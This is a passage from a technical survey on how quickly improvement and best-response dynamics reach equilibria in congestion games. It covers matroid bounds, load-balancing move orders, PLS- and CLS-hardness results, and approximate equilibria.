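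They did find that best-response play, unlike improvement play in general, uses at most $2n$ resources, however many the game has. The proof is short when costs never fall with load. Suppose a player moves to an empty resource $e$ while another resource $e'$ is also empty. The player chose $e$, so it costs no more than $e'$ would. Anyone who later joins $e$ also finds it no more costly than $e'$, so the player's cost still doesn't exceed the cost of $e'$. Hence each player moves to an empty resource at most once. The $n$ players start on at most $n$ resources and add at most $n$ more. Replacing $m$ with $2n$ in the rank bound limits best-response play to $2n^3$ moves.

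In practice, play seems to be much shorter than in the worst cases. Ieong and colleagues drew random costs for 12 players and 6 resources and started play from all 6,188 ways of distributing the players. They tried three rules for who moves next: the player with the highest cost, each player in turn, or a random player. Play always stopped well within $nm = 72$ moves. Random costs probably lead to shorter play than a real network's costs would, but the worst cases do look contrived.

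### Strategies with several resources

The rank argument breaks down when a player can swap one resource for two. Suppose a player chooses between $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, where $a$ costs 10, $b$ costs 4 and $c$ costs 5, and the only other cost in the game is a 1 that somebody else pays. The ranks are:

| | Other resource | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

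Switching from $a$ to $b$ and $c$ lowers the player's cost from 10 to 9 but raises the sum of the ranks from 4 to 5, so the rank potential goes up on an improvement move. The ranks also don't determine which strategy the player prefers. If $a$ cost 8 instead of 10, the ranks would be the same, but the player would rather stay on $a$.

Even when all strategies have the same size, an improvement move can leave the sum of the ranks unchanged. Suppose a player chooses between $\{a, b\}$, with costs 1 and 10, and $\{c, d\}$, with costs 5 and 5. Switching from the first to the second lowers the player's cost by 1, but the ranks sum to 4 both before ($1 + 3$) and after ($2 + 2$).

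What does fix it is the matroid property, which lets a player get from one strategy to another by swapping resources one for one. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that if every player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, any sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium after at most

$$n^2 \cdot m \cdot r$$

moves, where $r$ is the size of the largest basis. (Textbooks call this size the rank of the matroid, which has nothing to do with the ranks of the costs.) Setting $r = 1$ gives back the bound for single resources.

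The proof must show that a best response lowers the sum of the ranks, not only the sum of the costs. Suppose a player switches from $S$ to a best response $T$.

1. A standard result on matroids pairs each resource $e$ that the player joins with a different resource $d$ that the player leaves, in such a way that replacing $e$ by $d$ in $T$ gives another basis.
2. In each pair, $e$ now costs the player no more than $d$ did before. If $d$ were cheaper, the player would have done better to keep $d$ and leave out $e$, and $T$ would not be a best response. (Nobody else has moved, so going back to $d$ would cost exactly what the player paid there before.)
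3. The player's total cost went down, so in at least one pair $e$ is strictly cheaper than $d$.
4. Each of these comparisons involves only two entries of the cost table, so it also holds for their ranks. The sum of the ranks therefore falls by at least 1.

The rank potential has at most $nr$ terms, one for each resource that each player uses, and each term is at most $nm$, so the bound is $n^2 m r$ moves. The example with two triangles that share an edge has 2 players, 5 resources and bases of size 2, which gives a bound of 40 moves, but play took only 3. If all resources have the same cost function, the table has only $n$ different entries and the bound drops to $n^2 r$.

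The theorem allows players to have different matroids, and their resources may overlap in any way. Costs may rise or fall with congestion, and they may be negative. Best responses are easy to compute, since a player can go through the resources in order of increasing cost and take each one that keeps the chosen set independent. For a spanning tree, the player skips every edge that would create a cycle. Simulating best responses therefore finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, as *Distributed control and game design* (2019) notes.

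Step 2 of the proof relies on the player making a best response. With arbitrary improvement moves the theorem is false, even for a single player. Ieong and colleagues consider one player who may use any subset of $k$ resources, which cost 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{k-1}$. The player starts with all of them and lowers the total cost by 1 at each move. That takes $2^k - 1$ moves, or more than a million for 20 resources, whereas a best response drops every resource in one move. (Adding $k$ free resources and requiring the player to take exactly $k$ in total makes this a matroid game and changes nothing else.) The sequence is this long because it includes moves such as giving up the resource that costs 4 for the two that cost 1 and 2. If players only replace one resource with a cheaper one at each move, each move is again a comparison of two entries, and the rank argument works for every improvement.

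Best responses can reach an equilibrium quickly and still end at one with a high total cost. Ieong and colleagues mention single-resource games in which best responses always end at an equilibrium whose total cost is around $nm$ times the lowest possible, unless play starts at an equilibrium with a low total cost. They give a polynomial algorithm that finds the equilibrium with the lowest total cost in single-resource games. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking showed that this problem is NP-hard when strategies are spanning trees.

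The proof takes a graph with $n$ nodes and $n$ players, each of whom builds a spanning tree, and makes an edge free if exactly $n - 1$ players use it and costly otherwise. All players can build their trees for free only if the graph has a cycle through all its nodes and each player leaves out a different edge of that cycle. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is NP-complete.

### In what sense the matroid property is necessary

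Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking also proved a converse for conditions that apply to each player's strategies separately. Suppose that no strategy in a set contains another and that the set is not the set of bases of a matroid. If enough players each have a copy of this set, one can choose which resources they share, and non-negative costs that never fall with load, so that the game has an exponentially long sequence of best responses.

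Assuming that no strategy contains another loses no generality, because with non-negative costs a larger strategy never beats a smaller one inside it and can be deleted in advance. After this pruning, no condition on individual strategy sets weaker than the matroid property can guarantee fast convergence for every way of sharing resources and every choice of costs.

A particular game without the matroid property can still converge quickly. Its costs may be small, in which case the bound $nmD$ applies, or its players may share too few resources to slow each other down. The theorem also guarantees only that some long sequence exists, so other sequences of moves in the same game may be short.

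Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking show that whenever a player's set of strategies is not a matroid, the costs of all but three resources can be fixed so that the player faces a one-for-two swap. For example, if a player chooses between $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c, d\}$ and $b$ has zero cost, the choice is between $a$ alone and $c$ together with $d$, which is the situation where ranks failed. They also show that players who face such choices can be linked into a binary counter, which is described with the exponential examples.

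The guarantee of quick convergence requires the matroid to be over the resources that carry the costs. Suppose instead that each player builds a spanning tree on a set of computers, where every connection between two computers is a fixed route through an underlying network. Replacing one connection then swaps a whole route for another. Finding an equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete, even though each player still solves a spanning-tree problem.

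Network games with long paths therefore have no general guarantee of this kind. Chien and Sinclair prove a weaker guarantee in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*. If players ignore small savings, the number of moves is polynomially bounded in symmetric games whose costs don't jump too sharply.

### Who moves first in load balancing

The bounds so far hold for every order of moves. When players have weights, the order can greatly affect the number of moves. The standard setting is load balancing, where $n$ jobs run on $m$ identical machines and each job's cost is the total weight on its machine. Replacing costs by ranks doesn't help here, because there can be $2^n$ possible loads. It also destroys the costs' affine form, on which the potential of a weighted game depends.

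Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour, in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibria* (2003), let a controller decide which job moves next, while the job itself decides where to go. Consider six jobs with weights 1, 1, 3, 3, 9 and 9, all on the first of two machines. The table compares two rules for the controller, and gives the weight of the job that moves and the resulting loads:

| Move | Heaviest willing job first | Lightest willing job first |
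|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9: (17, 9) | 1: (25, 1) |
| 2 | 3: (14, 12) | 1: (24, 2) |
| 3 | 1: (13, 13) | 3: (21, 5) |
| 4 | – | 3: (18, 8) |
| 5 | – | 9: (9, 17) |
| 6 | – | 1: (10, 16) |
| 7 | – | 1: (11, 15) |
| 8 | – | 3: (14, 12) |
| 9 | – | 1: (13, 13) |

If the lightest jobs move first, the small jobs move to the second machine, and then a job of weight 9 joins them and causes small jobs to move back. The same pattern with $n$ jobs, two of each weight 1, 3, 9 and so on, takes $n^2/4$ moves.

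If the heaviest of the $n$ jobs that can improve always moves next and makes a best response, no job moves twice, so play stops within $n$ moves. The proof uses the fact that the smallest machine load never decreases. A job of weight $w$ moves from a machine with load $L$ to one with the smallest load $\ell$ only if $\ell + w < L$. Afterwards the two machines have loads $\ell + w$ and $L - w$, both above $\ell$.

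Suppose a job $J$ has no improving move, and a job no heavier than $J$ joins its machine. The newcomer chose that machine because it had the smallest load. If $J$ moved, it would add at least as much weight as the newcomer did, to a machine at least as loaded as $J$'s was before the newcomer arrived, so it stays. Only the arrival of a heavier job can give $J$ an improving move. When the controller always picks the heaviest job that can improve, all heavier jobs have no improving move, and by the same reasoning this remains true. Schuurman and Vredeveld had stated this bound in 2001 without a proof.

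The other rules fall in between, or much further out. All the bounds in the table assume best responses:

| Who moves next | Moves until equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Heaviest willing job | At most $n$ |
| Job that has wanted to move for longest | At most $n(n+1)/2$ |
| Random willing job | At most $n(n+1)/2$ on average |
| Lightest willing job | Can be at least $(n/K)^K / (2 \cdot K!)$, with $K$ different weights on $K + 1$ machines |
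| Any order, whole-number weights adding up to $W$ | At most $W + n$ |

With 200 jobs on 11 machines, the heaviest-first rule needs at most 200 moves, a random order needs at most 20,100 on average, and the lightest-first rule can take more than 1.4 million. The lightest-first rule is close to the worst possible choice, since Even-Dar and colleagues show that no order takes more than a constant times $(n/K + 1)^K$ moves.

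The last row of the table is the weighted version of the $nmD$ bound, which is good for small weights but poor for weights with many digits.

If all weights are equal, the game is again a congestion game with single resources, and the rank argument gives a bound of $n^2 m$ moves in any order. The journal version, *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing* (2007), proves that some order needs at most $nm$ moves, even if machines have different speeds and each job can use only some of them. Another order takes at least a constant fraction of $nm$ moves.

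They also treat machines on which the same job can have different weights, as when one server suits it better than another. Play still stops. The mover leaves a machine with load $L$, and afterwards both machines involved have loads below $L$. With whole-number weights, both are at most $L - 1$, so the sum of $4^{\text{load}}$ over the machines drops by at least

$$4^L - 2 \cdot 4^{L-1} = 4^L / 2$$

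That gives an upper bound of about $4^W/2$ moves, where $W$ is the sum of each job's largest weight. Always moving a job from the most loaded machine lowers the bound to $4mW + m \cdot 4^{W/m + w_{\max}}/2$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest single weight. Both bounds are exponential, and Even-Dar and colleagues don't claim that play can take that long.

The heaviest-first rule is easy to adopt. It needs a controller who knows the weights, but each job still chooses its own machine. If nobody knows the weights, picking at random among the jobs that would gain by moving raises the bound on the number of moves by a factor of about $n/2$.

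### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Some equilibria are stable only because a player is indifferent. Suppose two players choose between link $A$, which costs 1 for one user and 2 each for two, and link $B$, which costs 2 for one user and 3 each for two. If player 1 is on $A$ and player 2 is on $B$, this is an equilibrium, because player 1's cost would rise from 1 to 3 by switching and player 2's cost would stay at 2. But if there is any chance that player 1 ends up on $B$ by mistake, player 2 has a lower expected cost on $A$, because when the mistake happens player 2's cost is 1 on $A$ and 3 on $B$.

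Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) rules out such cases. It is a limit, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, of equilibria in games where every player chooses every strategy with at least a small probability $\varepsilon$. In the example, both players choosing $A$ is a perfect equilibrium.

Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that in symmetric matroid games best responses reach a perfect equilibrium within the same $n^2 \cdot m \cdot r$ moves. Each player picks one strategy but plays every other one by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Players respond to the expected cost of each resource, which is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$. The algorithm compares two polynomials without giving $\varepsilon$ a value, first by their constant terms, then by their coefficients of $\varepsilon$ if those are equal, and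 so on.

With eight players, allowing for mistakes breaks the tie at (4,2,2), where a player on link 3 would have the same cost on link 1. When the other seven can make mistakes, link 3 has an expected cost of $5 + 4\varepsilon$, because six of them might move to it by mistake and only one might leave. Link 1 has an expected cost of $5 - 5\varepsilon$, because four might leave and three might move to it. The player therefore moves to link 1, and play stops at (5,2,1). In this game, allowing for mistakes leads the players away from the equilibrium with the lower total cost.

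The bound $nmD$ would be useless here, because a move may save only a multiple of $\varepsilon$. The rank argument works however little a move saves, and requires only that the game with mistakes is still a matroid congestion game. Symmetry ensures this. When all players have the same strategies, each is equally likely to use a given resource by mistake, so the resource's expected cost depends only on how many players intend to use it. If some players could never use the resource, its expected cost would depend on which players intend to use it.

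Each step also takes polynomial time if the algorithm knows how many strategies contain each resource, which it needs to compute the expected costs. On parallel links, each resource is in exactly one strategy.

Outside such structured games, allowing for mistakes can make play much longer or much shorter. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games in which ordinary best responses always stop after polynomially many moves, while best responses that allow for mistakes can take exponentially many. They also construct potential games in which the reverse is true.

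## Games in which improvement moves take exponentially long

The exponentially long play that Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking found outside matroid games comes from a game in which play counts in binary.

Each bit of the counter has three resources, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and two main players. The bit player uses $x$ while the bit is 0 and $y$ while it is 1. The reset player rests on $z$ but can move to $y$. Helper players also use $x$, one for every higher bit. From most to least expensive, the costs are: $x$ with all its helpers, $y$ shared, $z$, $y$ alone, and $x$ with a helper missing. When a bit is 0 and all the lower bits are 1, the counter can go up by one as follows:

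1. The reset player moves from $z$ to the empty $y$.
2. This move frees a small resource, and helpers move one after another until every lower bit has lost a helper from its $x$. The lower bit players now find $x$ cheapest and go back to it, so the lower bits return to 0.
3. The bit player moves from $x$ to $y$, because even a shared $y$ costs less than $x$ with all its helpers.
4. The reset player, who now shares $y$, returns to $z$. The helpers return too, and the lower bits can start counting again.

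Step 2 works because a helper who moves onto one freed resource gives up two others, so a single move by the reset player can spread to every lower bit.

With 20 bits, the counter goes up more than a million times before play stops. But the players can take a much shorter route. While a bit is 0 and $y$ is empty, the bit player can save even more by moving straight to $y$, without waiting for the reset player. If every bit player does this, play stops after 20 moves.

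So a controller who chose the order of moves could avoid the long sequence, as the heaviest-first rule does in load balancing. In *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026) distinguish problems where some sequence of improving steps is exponentially long from problems where, from certain starts, every sequence is. The second property can be much harder to prove. For example, one method for the travelling salesman problem shortens a round trip by replacing two of its edges at a time. Lueker showed in 1975 that some sequences of these steps are exponentially long, but the 2026 paper was the first to prove that, from certain starts, every sequence is.

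Congestion games have the second property too. The proof treats finding an equilibrium as one of many local search problems, and it gives evidence that no other algorithm finds equilibria quickly.

### Equilibria as local optima

In a local search problem, every solution has a value and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a solution that no neighbour beats. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988. A problem belongs to it if polynomial algorithms exist for three jobs:

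- produce some solution to start from
- compute the value of a given solution
- find a better neighbour of a given solution, or confirm that there is none

In the local search problem for a congestion game, the solutions are the strategy profiles, the value of a profile is its Rosenthal potential, and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. When a player changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost, so the local minima of the potential are the pure equilibria.

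Finding an improving move, or confirming that none exists, is easy if the game lists every player's strategies. A network can have exponentially many paths, but a shortest-path algorithm still finds a best response if each edge is weighted by the delay the player would face there. Finding a pure equilibrium is therefore in PLS.

Membership in PLS doesn't make a problem easy. It guarantees that each step is quick, but not that there are few steps.

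Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is probably not NP-hard, so the usual evidence that a problem is hard is not available. The lecture slides *Computing a Nash Equilibrium of a Congestion Game* explain why. Suppose a fast procedure could turn any logical formula into a congestion game, and turn any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict "unsatisfiable". Every congestion game has an equilibrium, so for every unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium would be a short proof of unsatisfiability that anyone could check. Then NP would equal coNP, which few researchers believe.

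The substitute is PLS-completeness. A PLS-reduction from one problem to another uses one polynomial-time algorithm to turn instances of the first problem into instances of the second, and another to turn local optima of the second back into local optima of the first. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every problem in PLS reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PLS-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PLS, and researchers generally assume that no such algorithm exists.

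### From cuts to congestion games

The simplest reduction to congestion games starts from local max-cut. The input is a graph with weighted edges. A cut puts each vertex on the left or the right, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the two sides. The problem is to find a cut that no single vertex can improve by changing sides. If all the weights are 1, local search finds such a cut in at most as many steps as there are edges, since each step adds at least 1 to the cut's weight. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that the problem is PLS-complete with arbitrary weights.

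Kesselheim (2020), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, a set of lecture notes, gives the reduction in full. Each vertex becomes a player. Each edge $e$ with weight $w_e$ becomes two resources, $e_L$ and $e_R$, both with the cost function

$$f(1) = 0, \qquad f(2) = w_e$$

Each player chooses either the left resource of every edge at their vertex or the right resource of every edge. Only the two endpoints of an edge can use its resources, so the load never exceeds 2. A player's cost is the sum of the weights $w_e$ of the edges to neighbours on the same side.

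Each profile corresponds to one cut. An edge within one side adds $0 + w_e$ to the potential, and an edge between the sides adds nothing. If $W$ is the total weight of all the edges, then

$$\Phi(s) = W - \text{weight of the cut}$$

A move that lowers the potential therefore raises the weight of the cut by the same amount, and the pure equilibria are exactly the locally optimal cuts.

Take a triangle with vertices A, B and C, where edge AB has weight 1, BC has weight 2 and AC has weight 3. The total weight is 6, and there are four ways to divide the players:

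| Division | Weight of cut | Potential | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one side | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A alone | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C alone | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last division is an equilibrium. Switching sides alone would raise A's cost from 1 to 3, B's from 1 to 2, and C's from 0 to 5.

Suppose all three players start on the left. If C moves first, play stops after one move. If B moves first, C may follow to the right, lowering its cost from 3 to 2. B then returns to the left, lowering its cost from 2 to 1. This sequence takes three moves, and the potential falls from 6 to 3, then 2, then 1. Each player has only two strategies, so every improvement move is also a best response, and restricting players to best responses does not speed up play.

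Fabrikant and colleagues proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in three kinds of congestion game:

- general congestion games
- symmetric games
- network games where players may have different origins and destinations

The reduction for general games is much like the one from max-cut, but it starts from logical clauses with three variables each, and a resource has zero delay until all three players of a clause choose it.

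The symmetric case follows from the general one by adding a new resource for each player $i$ to all of that player's strategies. The resource has zero delay for one user and an enormous delay for two or more. Every player may then choose any strategy from any player's original set. There are as many new resources as players, so if two players share one, another is free, and either of the two can reduce their delay by switching to a strategy that contains it. At an equilibrium, each new resource therefore has exactly one user, which means that exactly one player uses a strategy from each original player's set.

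### When every sequence is long

Fabrikant and colleagues also derived two results about play in these three kinds of game. The first is that some games have starting profiles from which every sequence of improvement moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long, regardless of who moves when or which improvement they choose. This result depends on no unproved assumption, whereas PLS-completeness is evidence of hardness only if some problems in PLS have no polynomial algorithm.

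The long sequences come from older local search problems through tight reductions, a stricter kind of reduction that Schäffer and Yannakakis introduced. A tight reduction must meet an extra condition, which ensures that the new problem has no shortcut past the steps of the old one. *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (2026) notes that tight reductions preserve the property that, from some starting point, every sequence is exponentially long. This is easy to see in the reduction from max-cut, because each vertex switch that improves the cut is one improvement move in the game.

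Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, give a graph where the whole process is visible. It consists of layers, and each new layer is a path of eight vertices, $v_1$ to $v_8$. At any moment, exactly one vertex in the whole graph can improve the cut. The construction rests on two devices:

- The vertices $v_2$, $v_4$, $v_6$ and $v_8$ are followers. The edge to the previous vertex on the path outweighs all their other edges combined, so each changes sides immediately after the vertex before it.
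- The vertices $v_3$, $v_5$ and $v_7$ wait. Their two edges on the path have equal weights, so after the previous vertex moves, the path leaves them indifferent. A third edge of weight 1 or −1 to the last vertex of the layer below breaks the tie, but only when that layer has finished its own moves.

The moves of $v_2$, $v_4$ and $v_6$ each start the layer below. One pass through a layer thus takes its own eight moves and three full passes through the layer below:

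$$L_n = 8 + 3L_{n-1}, \qquad L_0 = 2$$

The solution is $L_n = 6 \cdot 3^n - 4$. The graph with $n$ layers above the base has $8n + 4$ vertices, including two that start the process and never move:

| Layers above the base | Players | Moves until equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 | 1,454 |
| 10 | 84 | 354,290 |
| 20 | 164 | 20,920,706,402 |

At one move per second, the 164 players would need about 660 years, and there is no other order in which they could move.

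Some edges have negative weights, so their endpoints prefer to be on the same side. The congestion game can still have costs that never fall with load. For an edge with weight $-w$, one endpoint uses $e_L$ when it is on the left and $e_R$ when it is on the right, and the other endpoint does the reverse. They share a resource, and each incur a cost of $w$, exactly when they are on different sides.

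The bound $nmD$ doesn't rule out such long play, because the largest weight with 20 layers is $2^{64}$, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

Fabrikant and colleagues also concluded that finding an equilibrium that improvement moves can reach from a given starting profile is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Following play needs little memory because the computer only has to store the current profile.

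Conversely, play can be as hard to predict as any computation that uses little memory. Such a computation can be treated as a local search problem in which a solution is the content of the memory together with a clock reading, later readings are better, and the only improving step is to carry out the next instruction. The local optimum at the end contains the result. Tight reductions also preserve this property, so a congestion game can have a starting profile from which the players' moves work through the whole computation.

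Finding any equilibrium is probably much easier than finding one that play reaches from a given start. A proposed equilibrium is quick to check, but there is probably no quick way to check that play from a given start leads to it. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking note that deciding whether best responses can lead from one given profile to another is also PSPACE-complete.

### Threshold games and a simpler proof for networks

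The network case is the hard part of the theorem by Fabrikant and colleagues. Their proof reworks a reduction they call possibly the most complex in the literature, apart from one famous theorem. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking replaced this proof with a short one that shows more clearly where the difficulty comes from.

The construction uses threshold games, in which each player either stays out, using a private resource at a fixed cost called the player's threshold, or joins in, using a fixed set of shared resources. Local max-cut reduces to these games even if at most two players can share a resource. Each edge $e$ becomes a shared resource that costs nothing for one user and $w_e$ each for two. Each vertex becomes a player whose threshold is half the total weight of the vertex's edges. A player then prefers to join in exactly when less than half of this weight is on edges to players who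 are already in.

In the triangle, the thresholds are 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.5 for C. If only C is in, C has no delay, A's delay is 2 and would rise to 3 if A joined, and B's is 1.5 and would rise to 2 if B joined. If only A and B are in, each has a delay of 1, and C's delay is 2.5 and would rise to 5 if C joined. These are the only two equilibria, and both separate C from A and B.

A threshold game with $n$ players can be encoded as a routing game on a grid of $n$ rows and $n$ columns, where edges lead only right or down. Player $i$ starts at the left end of row $i$ and has to reach the bottom of column $i$. To join in, the player goes along row $i$ to column $i$ and then down. For any two players, these routes meet at exactly one point, which has the delay of the resource they share. To stay out, the player takes a private edge directly from start to destination.

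The players must not find better routes through the grid. Each step to the right in row $i$ therefore costs $i \cdot D$, where $D$ is larger than all the costs of the threshold game together, and steps down are free. A player who went down early would have to make some steps to the right in a lower and more expensive row, which costs at least $D$ more and can't be worth it. The direct edge costs as much as the player's own steps to the right, plus the threshold. For the triangle with $D = 20$:

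| Player | Steps to the right | Cost of these steps | Direct edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (row 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B (row 2) | 1 | 40 | 41.5 |
| C (row 3) | 2 | 120 | 122.5 |

For example, B's cost is 40 plus the costs at the meeting points with A and C if it takes the grid, or 41.5 if it takes the direct edge. Subtracting 40 from both options gives B's choice in the threshold game. Because the reduction is tight, the exponentially long sequences also carry over. With different costs, the same grid works for undirected networks.

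### Slow play where an equilibrium is easy to compute

Improvement moves can take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium even in symmetric network games, where solving a flow problem finds one in polynomial time. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking showed this by adding a common origin and a common destination to the networks above. An edge runs from the common origin to each player's old starting point, and another runs from each old endpoint to the common destination. Each new edge has zero delay when one player uses it, and a delay greater than that of any route through the old network when two do.

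Suppose the players start on their old routes, with one player on each new edge. Anyone who moved to an occupied new edge would be worse off, so all players keep their old starting points and endpoints. They behave exactly as in the original game, so if every best-response sequence was exponentially long there, every such sequence is also exponentially long in the new game.

This doesn't make symmetric network games as hard as the others, because the new game has additional equilibria. In the new game, players can combine one original player's starting point with another's endpoint. In the triangle's grid, if all three players use their own routes, their steps to the right have delays of 0, 40 and 120, or 160 in total. If one player enters in row 1 and leaves at the bottom of column 3, while another enters in row 3 and leaves at the bottom of column 1, the total falls to 80. The flow algorithm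 finds a solution of this kind, which gives no information about the equilibria of the original game. Players who make their own improvement moves from the bad start never reach it.

An even simpler game has the same split. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, study variables in a line, each with five possible values. Each neighbouring pair has a score that depends on their two values, and local search changes one variable at a time to raise the total score. With $2n + 1$ variables, some starting assignment allows exactly one improving change at each step, and the search from there takes $2^{n+3} - 7$ steps.

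This is also a congestion game, by a translation that Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) describe for a larger class of games in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*. Each variable becomes a player. Each neighbouring pair gets one resource for every combination of their values, and a player uses every resource whose combination includes the value they picked for their own variable. Two neighbours share exactly one resource, the one for their chosen combination. Its cost is a large constant minus the number in the table when both use it, and zero when only one does.

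With 41 players, play takes 8,388,601 moves. An algorithm that knows the tables can instead go along the line once, recording the best total so far for each value of the current player. This uses 1,000 table entries and finds the profile with the lowest potential, which is an equilibrium.

Long play is thus no proof that equilibria are hard to compute. For max-cut, the number of edges at each vertex separates the two questions:

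| Most edges at any vertex | Improving sequences | Finding a local optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always at most quadratic in the number of vertices | Polynomial |
| 4 | Every sequence can be exponentially long | Open |
| 5 | Every sequence can be exponentially long | PLS-complete |

### Whether mixed strategies help

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so an algorithm that may return either has more possible answers. In the hard games above, a mixed equilibrium is trivial to find. If every player in the max-cut game tosses a coin to choose a side, each neighbour is equally likely to be on either side, so a player's expected cost is half the total weight of their edges whichever side they choose. No one can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium for every graph and every choice of weights. In the triangle, the expected costs are 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.5 for C. The threshold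 games also have an equilibrium in which every player joins in with probability one half.

The PLS results do not show that mixed equilibria are hard to find, and for years it was plausible that one could compute them quickly in all congestion games. Finding a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions lie at the end of a long path from a known starting point. Congestion games also have a potential, so finding a mixed equilibrium in them is in both PPAD and PLS and is unlikely to be complete for either.

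The problem of finding a mixed equilibrium fits in the class CLS (continuous local search), which contains the problems that reduce to finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function would stop. The expected potential is a smooth function of the players' probabilities, and at a mixed equilibrium no player can lower it by shifting probability from one strategy to another. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS.

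Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, is complete for this class. The input specifies a small allowed error. If the error were large, the problem would be easy, because gradient descent quickly finds a roughly stationary point. The problem is hard when the error must be exponentially small.

Their proof has to stop players from escaping into random choices, as the coin-tossers do. They start from a smooth function $\phi$ on a square and let two teams each choose a point, $x$ and $y$. All players receive the same payoff:

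$$-\|x - y\|^2 + \varepsilon \phi(x)$$

The first term rewards each team for being close to the other. If one team chooses at random, the other's best reply is near the average of its choices, so at an equilibrium both teams' choices lie close together. If $\phi$ sloped upward from there in some direction, a team that took a small step of length $d$ in that direction would lose an amount proportional to $d^2$ and gain an amount proportional to $d$. For small enough $d$ the gain is larger, so at an equilibrium $\phi$ has no upward slope in any direction a team can move.

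Most of the work is turning this into a game with few strategies, where many players each choose one binary digit of a coordinate. The smallest possible step may change many digits at once, as from 0111 to 1000, a step that none of these players could make alone. The game therefore includes another player who can override the last digits and make such a step by itself.

These games need interactions among five players at a time. Their strategies are arbitrary sets of resources, so the proof doesn't cover networks. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan extended the result to networks in September 2026, even for costs proportional to load.

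The hardness proof starts with games where each player has two strategies and interacts with others only in pairs. Any profile with the lowest potential in such a game is a pure equilibrium, so the reduction must recover a solution to the original CLS problem from both pure and mixed equilibria. It does this with a set of control players. If one of them randomises at an equilibrium, that player's part of the game gives a solution. If none does, their choices form a local optimum of a max-cut problem, which also translates into a solution.

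The last step puts these games into a grid like the one for threshold games, with one row and one column for each of a player's two strategies. Any route other than the two that represent these strategies costs more than one of them, whatever the other players do, so players never use it, even with a small probability.

The grid needs edges with constant costs, but here an edge's cost must be proportional to its load. Anagnostides and colleagues approximate constant costs by adding players who have only one route. With three real players, an edge that should cost 100 gets 432 of these extra players, and its cost to each player is 100/433 times the number of players on it. That cost is exactly 100 with one real player on the edge and about 100.23 with two.

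## Settling for approximate equilibria or slightly perturbed costs

In the layered max-cut graph, play lasts so long only because players respond to very small savings. A real driver might not change route to save a second on an hour's journey, and a model's costs are rarely accurate enough for such a saving to be meaningful. Two natural ways to avoid the hardness results are therefore to let players ignore small savings, or to add a little random noise to the costs while players still respond to every saving.

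### Approximate equilibria

A profile $s$ is a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium if no player can cut their cost by more than a factor $\rho$:

$$c_i(s) \le \rho \cdot c_i(t, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } t \in S_i$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is a pure equilibrium. Players can look for an approximate equilibrium by making only moves that cut the mover's cost by more than $\rho$. When no such move is left, they have found one. The eight players' three best responses from (8,0,0) cut the movers' costs by factors of 4, 1.75 and 1.5, so play stops earlier as $\rho$ grows:

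| Factor $\rho$ | Moves | Final loads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (5,2,1) | 37 |
| 1.5 | 2 | (6,2,0) | 44 |
| 2 | 1 | (7,1,0) | 51 |

(The block equilibria that come up later for parallel links relax the definition differently, by moving players in blocks of a fixed size.)

An approximation factor can be misleading when part of every cost is unavoidable. In the max-cut game on the triangle, each player uses two resources and has a total cost between 0 and 5. Adding 100 to the cost of every resource would leave the equilibria unchanged, but every player's cost would then lie between 200 and 205. Every profile would therefore be a 1.025-approximate equilibrium, including the one with all three players on the same side.

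### Why approximate moves are fast in symmetric games

Chien and Sinclair let a player move only if the move saves more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the player's current cost. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, play stops at an approximate equilibrium, where each player's cost is at most $1/(1 - 0.1) \approx 1.11$ times the cost of their best response.

To bound the number of moves, one would like each move to shrink the potential by some fixed proportion. This isn't automatic. The potential adds up costs from the whole game, and a player with a tiny cost can halve it without making any visible difference to the sum. Chien and Sinclair rule this out with two conditions on the game and a rule for who moves:

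- The game is symmetric.
- Every resource has an $\alpha$-bounded jump, meaning that one more user raises its cost by at most a factor $\alpha$: $f_e(k+1) \le \alpha f_e(k)$.
- The next mover is the player who can save the largest fraction of their cost.

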